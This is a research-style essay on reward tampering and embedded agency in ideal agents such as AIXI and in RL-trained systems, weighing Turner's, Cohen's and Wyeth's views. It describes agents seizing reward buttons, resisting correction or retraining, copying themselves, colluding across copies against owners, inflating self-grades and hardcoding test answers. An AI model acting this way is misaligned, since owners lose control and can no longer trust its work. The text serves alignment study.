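In Ring and Orseau's model, the threat comes mainly from outside the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied what changes an agent would make to itself in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. As part of each action, their agent chooses the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will have in the next cycle. It can make any such change at any time and knows what the change will do.

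In one example, a chess-playing agent submits its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command sets its own utility function to 1 for every possible history. Whether the agent uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future when calculating value, and which policy it expects to choose its later actions.

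The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent's original utility is the reward it receives, and that it earns an average of 0.5 per cycle by playing well. If it changed its utility function, it would stop trying to win and would earn 0.1 per cycle. It could also alter the chess program, which is part of the environment, to send a reward of 1 whatever happened on the board. The last three columns give the value each kind of agent would assign to ten cycles after each choice.

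| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act by | Play on | Change its own utility function | Alter the chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 5 | 1 | 10 |

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of the results about self-modification. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to 1 forever is always an optimal policy. An ignorant agent expects to keep choosing as it does now whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may wreck its own program by accident. A realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that keep its later actions optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard had earlier shown that some optimal policy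 never modifies itself. The 2016 result for realistic agents is stronger because it covers every optimal policy.

AIXI appears to belong in the second row. It scores every future with the same function $r(\cdot)$ and assumes that it will keep choosing perfectly. Everitt and colleagues say that agents built on a dualistic view are typically ignorant in this sense. So if AIXI's actions could change its program, it might damage the program through carelessness, but it would have no motive to edit $r(\cdot)$.

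The last column is the same for all three agents. Everitt and colleagues concede in a footnote that their theorem does not rule out an agent altering the chess program to give it high rewards. A realistic agent protects its goal, and if that goal is to receive reward, it will keep wanting to receive reward. Letting agents modify their own code therefore leaves the original motive for seizing reward intact and gives hedonistic agents a second way to go wrong. In the worst case, a hedonistic agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function. That is close to Ring and Orseau's result, though Everitt and colleagues also allow that the agent might not care about being shut down.

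Realistic agents resist correction if the designers wrote the wrong utility function, like the grid-world agent that avoided its user. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent would prefer to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. An ignorant agent is indifferent to being modified, so it does not resist correction, but it is also liable to break itself.

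*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this work that an agent treats the process that sets its goal, including the people who specify and enforce that goal, as something to shape. This fits the hedonistic agent, which rewrites its goal, and the realistic agent, which protects its goal from its designers. It does not fit the ignorant agent, whose calculations give it no reason to rewrite or protect its goal.

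The theorem about realistic agents allows the agent to change its own policy, but assumes that nothing else can change it and that percepts do not depend on what the agent does to itself. The usual worry is instead that something in the environment, such as an engineer or a magnet, will change the agent's program.

### Memories that the environment can forge

The environment can alter an agent's memory as well as its program. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment write the agent's entire record of its past, and the agent reads its latest reward from that record.

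The agent can detect a forged history if it contains an action that the agent's own policy would not have chosen. But in some environments, a reward-seeker settles into behaviour that a program can predict. From then on, the environment can swap one complete history for another any number of times, and every forged history will have the right length and agree with the agent's policy. A knowledge-seeker is harder to fool because its actions never become predictable in this way.

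They also describe a world in which AIXI's perfect reasoning is a handicap. The agent has two levers. The environment records which one the agent pulls in the second cycle, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 only for pulling the other. After each unrewarded pull, it resets the agent's memory to the same state. An agent that always makes the same choice from the same memory therefore keeps pulling the same lever and never gets a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin is rewarded half the time. AIXI is deterministic, so the claim that it collects the most reward on average holds only if nothing can reset its memory.

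### How much reward is there inside the agent?

The upper bound on total reward relies on AIXI's fixed channel. If reward is instead a number stored in the agent's own memory, the designer's choices no longer determine how large it can get or how often it arrives. The published work on embedded versions of AIXI does not seem to address either question, so the next paragraphs on them are analysis rather than established results.

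A memory location of 8 bits can hold numbers up to 255, and one of 9 bits can hold numbers up to 511. Each extra bit roughly doubles the largest possible reward. Suppose that in each cycle the agent can either add a bit and receive nothing, or fill the location and collect the number in it. If it adds bits for $k$ cycles and then collects forever, the total is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{(2\gamma)^k}{1-\gamma}$$

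where $\gamma$ is the discount per cycle. With a discount of 0.99, each further cycle of delay multiplies the total by 1.98, so waiting is always better and no policy is best. With a finite horizon, the agent spends all but the last one or two cycles adding bits.

An agent that has seized a fixed reward channel needs resources only to defend it, while an agent that can increase its own reward wants memory for its own sake. A designer could cap the reward at 1, but the cap would be a line of code in the same memory, which a hedonistic agent would delete and a realistic agent would leave in place.

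The rate of reward updates is just as uncertain. An agent that runs its own hardware could update its stored reward once per second or a thousand times per second. If value is the sum of the rewards at each update, an hour at the maximum reward of 1 is worth 3,600 at the slower rate and 3.6 million at the faster one.

Discounting per update doesn't remove the incentive. With a discount of 0.99 per update and a 1 percent risk of interruption per second, the value of a seized reward is about 50 at one update per second, as in the earlier table of risks. At a thousand updates per second, the risk per update falls to about 0.00001 and the value rises to 99.9. The agent gains as much from the faster clock as from a fence that cut the risk a thousandfold. The faster clock also makes it care about much less of the real future, because a hundred updates now take a tenth of a second. An agent with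 this kind of discount might therefore want a faster processor more than it wants the world's energy.

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) considers agents that their environment can copy, move or delete, and lists several ways to define which future observations such an agent should regard as its own. The agent could count the observations of all its copies, of whatever runs on the same hardware, or of every agent with the same memory.

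The answers lead to different behaviour. In one of his cases, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$, or let the environment copy it to another robot, where the copy gets $R$. The original gets 0 and is then deleted. An agent tied to its hardware always stays. An agent that weights all its copies equally values always copying at $R/(2-\gamma)$ and always staying at $R'/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it copies only if $R$ is more than 11 times $R'$. AIXI copies whenever $R$ is greater than $R'$, since it never expects to be the one that gets deleted.

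How an agent combines its copies' rewards would also affect how many resources it takes once it controls its reward. An agent that added up the rewards would have a reason to fill every available computer with copies of itself, while one that averaged them would gain nothing from a second copy with the same reward.

### A world with no channel at all

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring do away with the channel completely. They first let the environment write anything it likes into the agent's memory, which makes a separate exchange of actions and percepts unnecessary. Then they remove the outside device that ran the program, so that the environment computes the agent. This also drops the assumption that the agent has more computing power than its world. What remains is a series of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ of some part of the world, with the value

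$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\bigr]$$

The designers choose only the first state, within a limit on its length, and physics does the rest.

Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time. Utility could instead be the number of cells that are on in the whole grid.

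In this model, the designers' utility function is defined outside the agent, which settles what the maximum is, at what rate utility is counted, and how to treat copies. The function never exceeds 1, counts steps of the environment, and depends on whichever part of the world the designers specify. The agent doesn't need to contain any representation of it. These three questions become difficult again if the designers define utility as the number in some part of the agent's memory.

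When rewards can depend on the agent's code, every reward-seeking program has some environment that always gives it 0 and gives every other program 1. So no reward-seeking program can do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence, and it seems to state the problem of embedded agency more than solve it.

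### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change. Their joint AIXI treats the whole history, including its own actions, as the output of an unknown program, and plans with the resulting predictions of percepts. Its actions therefore become evidence about the world, as in the example where pulling the right lever raised the weight of environment B.

This can damage joint AIXI's ability to learn. Suppose an environment has two actions, 0 and 1, sends no observations, and returns the action as the reward. A person would see the rule after a few cycles, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI does not learn it for some infinite sequence of actions. As that sequence continues, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to all the correct rewards up to that point falls towards 0, while the probability that AIXI assigns to them stays above a fixed positive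 number.

The repair is to normalize the beliefs by rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. The predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for stochastic environments is an open problem. The success of the repair suggests that Joint AIXI failed in the example because some of its probability was missing, not because it came to expect the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues interpret missing probability as the chance of death, and an agent that did the same would expect that it might die in a world that only echoes its actions.

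The failure needs a series of actions that no program can compute, chosen as if by an adversary. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a series, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, prefers to give the agent a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that may consult the device. The agent's hypotheses can then include the agent itself. His version plans one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of assuming them. He compares it with AIXI in a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, whereas an agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

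The drawback is that the agent can doubt its own future actions. Wyeth describes an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but never jumps in, because they aren't sure they will choose to swim once in the water. He tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself comes close to optimal behaviour, but has since marked the proof as broken.

These results are about learning and don't determine how such an agent treats reward. Joint AIXI still maximizes the rewards in its percepts, which still arrive through a fixed channel. If it learns that pressing the button brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, it has the same reason to press it as AIXI does. If it never learns this, it may leave the button alone, but it would probably also be bad at sorting parcels.

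Self-prediction might matter more when there are several agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that an agent can cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma if it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, whereas betrayal is the rational choice in standard game theory. If owners set one copy to guard another's reward button, the two copies might cooperate against the owners for the same reason, although the paper does not examine that case.

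### Two changes compared

Changing the agent's goal and opening the boundary between agent and environment are separate choices, and theorists have worked out at least one model for each of the four combinations. The evidence is weakest for the combination that makes both changes. Orseau and Ring define the best program for their cellular automaton but do not find it, and their agent protects part of itself only because they made that its goal. If the goal were to maximize the number of live cells, the agent's own pattern would matter only as far as it helped produce them.

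| | Boundary kept | Boundary opened |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward in the percept** | Ring and Orseau, first part: the reward-seeker sets its delusion box to send the maximum reward | Ring and Orseau, second part: the optimal reward-seeker does the same and, in the special case, acts only to keep its program intact |
| **Goal about the world** | Hibbard's model-based agent: in his worked example, it leaves its observations alone because it needs accurate ones | Orseau and Ring's cellular automaton: the best initial program keeps the "heart" pattern intact for as long as possible, and there is no reward to falsify |

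## Does the argument apply to systems that are trained by reward but do not observe it?

The agents described so far either receive reward in their input or pursue a goal that a designer wrote down for them. Most neural networks trained by reinforcement learning do neither. The training program uses reward to adjust the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The network's input need not include the reward, and there is usually no more reward once training ends. The argument about AIXI therefore doesn't automatically apply to these networks, and researchers disagree about whether it applies to them.

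### One training step

Suppose the parcel-sorting robot runs a tiny network with one weight, $\theta$. Given a camera image, it chooses the correct shelf with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the nearest shelf otherwise. The weight starts at 0, so $p$ is 1/2. REINFORCE, a standard training algorithm, changes the weight after each choice:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\partial\theta}$$

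$x$ is the input, $a$ is the action the network took, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The derivative measures how strongly raising $\theta$ would increase the likelihood of the action just taken. If that action was choosing the correct shelf, the derivative equals $1-p$, or 1/2.

The robot chooses the correct shelf and the supervisor presses the button, so $r$ is 1. If $b$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 1 (real step sizes are much smaller), $\theta$ rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of choosing the correct shelf rises to 57 percent. With a reward of 0, $\theta$ would have fallen by 0.2, and the probability would have fallen to 45 percent. The reward determines the size and direction of the change, but $x$ contains only the camera image.

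AIXI instead adds the same reward of 1 to its history, reweights its hypotheses and looks for actions that would bring more reward. Its decision rule stays the same. If its hypotheses predict that pressing the button with its own arm yields a reward of 1 in every cycle, it can decide to press it even if it has never done so before.

REINFORCE strengthens only actions the network has already taken. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each cycle, the chance that it presses it at least once in 10,000 cycles of training is about 1 percent. Until it does, no update directly reinforces pressing, though a larger network might start pressing because of what it learned from other actions.

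### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the best-known statement of this difference. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

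Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the signal updates the agent's cognition. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognizing rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns how the button works, pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press it again, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

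A system trained by reward might even have a reason to refuse to reward itself. A robot that cares about tidy rooms can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would train it to tidy less. Turner thinks most people avoid becoming addicts for similar reasons.

But a robot that wants to keep its present goals may still want control of the button. Turner attributes this point to the researcher Quintin Pope, who expects such an AI to secure the button so that nobody can change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power rather than reward. The difference may matter little to the owners, since they lose control of the button either way.

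Turner argues that two common arguments for reward-seeking fail. One appeals to theorems that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly raises the estimates for states that lead to high-value ones. If people learned this way, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it. But real agents don't explore everything, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

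The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

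Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but says that, as far as he knows, AIXI is not the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs about which algorithms produce reward optimizers. It also reports that another writer, Gwern, disputes how narrow the exceptions are.

Turner's case depends on the order in which a system learns things. The robot becomes interested in rubbish before it has any idea of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. A language model, by contrast, has already read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including stories about machines that want it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case,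 and it seems to be the weakest part of his argument as applied to today's systems.

People are also an awkward example. Turner guesses that most people about to eat a pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the reverse. He expects trained systems to care somewhat about reward, but not primarily.

### Cohen's reply

When asked about Turner's argument on Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen gave the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game, the agent must find out what counts as success, so it needs to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls any such observation reward. Since the agent can act on whatever produces the observation, his argument about tampering applies.

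This definition removes part of the disagreement. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it is convinced reward comes from winning, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. A chatbot that tries to make people write "perfect, that's great" is a reward-maximizer in his sense, regardless of what number its trainers used as the reward.

They still disagree about how a highly capable system would turn out. Cohen thinks a general agent could stay convinced of one fixed goal only if it had an enormous built-in bias towards that goal. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person "without trying". He grants that narrow programs do this, so his point applies only to systems that perform well across many unfamiliar tasks.

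Cohen discusses a game in which a star always appears on the right during training. An agent may learn to go right instead of going to the star. When the star later appears on the left, a competent agent should try one of these behaviors, see whether it brings reward, and adjust. In some experiments the agent can't do this because it no longer receives reward. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use, which gives developers a reason to let their systems see some form of reward.

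Cohen's answer about evolution is less effective against Turner, whose essay is about model-free algorithms. Cohen points out that evolution has not adapted people to sperm banks because it is slow and tests each change only in real lives. A model-based training algorithm, by contrast, could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise.

### What evidence would separate them?

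A robot that wants parcels on shelves and a robot that wants reward may behave identically during ordinary training. Turner's definition supplies the basic test for telling them apart, which is to give the robot a choice between reward with no parcel shelved and a shelved parcel with no reward. The robot must also understand the choice, because ignoring a reward button it doesn't know about reveals little about its goals.

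Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* shows why a single test would not be enough. It describes systems that want a high reward for their current action, and others that want developers to select them for deployment and would give up reward to be selected. It distinguishes both from systems that cheat by rote, for example by writing the expected answer to a faulty test directly into a program. The table applies these ideas to the parcel-sorting robot.

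| What training has produced | Choice between reward and parcels | Behaviour with control of the button |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that used to earn reward | Does whatever it usually did in training | Ignores the button, unless pressing became a habit |
| A goal of shelving parcels | Parcels | May disable it, to keep its goal from changing |
| A goal of receiving reward | Reward | Sends itself the maximum and defends the button |
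| A goal of being deployed | Whichever makes deployment likelier | Leaves it alone if tampering would count against it |

Another test would be to change what determines the reward. If the supervisor announces that a scanner at the door now determines it, a robot that wants reward should turn its attention to the scanner at once, while a robot acting from habit would need more training before its behavior changed.

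### Language models that grade themselves

In Africa and Ting's experiment, language models could set their own reward but did not receive it as input. The training method was REINFORCE, the same as in the example with one weight. Each model trained for 500 rounds on a cycle of 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

- The model gave an answer, and an external measure of its quality was the reward.
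- The model gave an answer and then a grade for it, but the reward was still the external measure.
- The model gave an answer and a grade, and the grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade controlled the reward. For summaries, where accuracy meant overlap with a reference text, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by 0.92, and about 0.37 of that gap arose because the grade controlled the reward. For film reviews, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.20 when the grade controlled the reward, and was close to or below it otherwise.

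The arithmetic of one update explains much of this. Suppose a model writes a poor summary, which an external measure scores at 0.2, and grades it 0.9. If the reward is the model's grade and the recent average reward is 0.5, the update is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Africa and Ting combined the probabilities of the answer and the grade in a single update, so this positive factor makes both the poor summary and the high grade more likely. If the reward is the external measure and its recent average is also 0.2, the factor is 0 and nothing changes.

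The model doesn't need to know that reward exists for this process to work. It sometimes gives a high grade by chance, and training makes high grades more common. Turner's and Cohen's accounts predict this equally well, so the experiment confirms that letting a system grade itself is dangerous but doesn't show which account is right. A useful follow-up would be to tell the trained models that low grades now bring more reward. A model that wanted reward would lower its grades, while one that had acquired a habit would keep them high.

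Africa and Ting recommend separating grades from reward, but warn that this may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, as in the last row of the table.

### An ideal agent without a model of the world

Turner limits his essay to model-free methods. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives a reason to think that a system can aim at its reward without a model of its environment, at least if it is an ideal agent that observes its rewards. For each available action, the paper's agent, AIQI, predicts only the discounted sum of rewards that will follow over a fixed number of cycles. It never predicts camera images or the effects of cutting a cable. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random.

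AIQI learns from its own record of which rewards followed which actions. It can't compute the total reward that follows an action until those rewards have arrived, so it adds completed totals to the record at widely spaced intervals.

The paper proves that, with probability 1, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays there. A smaller margin requires finer predictions and less random action. The proof assumes that AIQI's initial beliefs give some weight to the true pattern of future rewards. That pattern depends on AIQI's own behaviour, so the assumption is partly about AIQI itself. A reflective oracle is one way to satisfy it. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. The paper cites an earlier proof that no deterministic policy can achieve this for every margin below 1/4.

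Suppose that working gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle, and that seizing the button takes ten cycles without reward, always succeeds and gives a reward of 1 per cycle from then on. With a discount of 0.99, working forever has a normalized value of 0.8 and seizing the button has a value of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. If the button remains available and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, AIQI can't settle into working forever and must eventually seize the button or find something almost as good, although it has no model of the button.

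The theorem sets no time limit. In this example, the proof allows AIQI to act at random in at most one cycle in 20,000. If it could discover the seizure only through ten random actions in a row, the chance of this in any given ten cycles would be about $10^{-43}$. It might discover the seizure sooner by generalizing from other experience, but Turner's objection to convergence theorems clearly applies here, because an agent that is certain to find the button in the limit may still not find it within the warehouse's lifetime.

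AIQI can also fail where AIXI succeeds if it has to learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose its record shows a worker who often walks to the button but never presses it. AIQI judges the walk by the low rewards the worker received afterwards. AIXI could use the same record to learn where the button is and plan to press it. The paper proves that a gap of this kind exists in general. Removing the model changes how an agent finds the button and what it can learn from others, but the agent still has an incentive to seize the button.

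### Will trained systems start to observe their reward?

In two posts from March and May 2026, Wyeth argues that the difference between AIXI and trained systems is shrinking. He accepts that current models don't receive reward as they run. But he writes in a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) that developers want models that keep learning while working on long tasks. Such a model might be updated many times during a single task, and a competent one could probably tell from those updates how well it was doing. Developers might also show it the reward, which would help them steer it.

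Wyeth considers three ways a system might still not pursue reward. Deployment may differ too much from training. The system may stop caring about reward when it reflects on what it is. Or it may have wanted something else all along, which coincided with reward until circumstances changed.

Conversations with Cohen have made him less worried about the last two. Training pushes a system towards reward on a huge variety of tasks, and people worry about neural networks only because they generalize well. He asks why a system would keep its abilities if a new year or a new president could disrupt its goal.

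This reply seems too hasty. A system can't remain capable if it is wrong about how the world works, because its plans will fail. A system with the wrong goal can still make plans that work, so training may correct false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. Wyeth says he is still confused about parts of the question.

His point about variety is better, and Turner partly anticipates it in his essay. If a system is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, its maze-solving is strengthened only in mazes, but an interest in reward could be strengthened in both tasks. Turner adds that the same training still favours systems that just do each task. So a broad range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, but not inevitable.

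*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (Wyeth, 2026) adds that the length of tasks matters. Models probably handle very short tasks with rules of thumb, which Wyeth considers safe only because it isn't very powerful. Training on long and varied tasks gives a large advantage to systems that explore and plan towards reward. As long as developers can shape behaviour only by rewarding it, taking over the reward button would still score well, however long they keep control. This argument concerns which policies would earn the most reward, and Wyeth offers no measurement that answers Turner's question of which policies training will actually find.

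Wyeth also doubts that the answer matters much for safety. He sees little reason for hope even if training produces a system that has a stranger goal than reward but performs just as well. Pope's robot, which takes the button to protect its goals, supports this view.

### Cheating on a task and seizing the reward

The most capable AI models often cheat on tasks. This may be a habit learned in training, though some people take it as evidence that the models want reward. For example, a programming agent asked to repair a faulty program might instead make it print the answers that the tests expect. This is an unintended way to pass, but it leaves the tests and the reward unchanged. If similar tricks passed during training, the agent may be repeating them by rote, which Redwood Research distinguishes from pursuing reward. The agent may even be cheating where no reward is on offer, since testing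 a finished model doesn't normally change its weights.

Seizing a reward channel would be stronger evidence because habit explains it less well. The agent would have to identify what determines its reward, give up some reward from the task to reach the channel, and keep control of it when the owners tried to take it back. If the channel were moved and the agent followed it without further training, habit would be an unlikely explanation.
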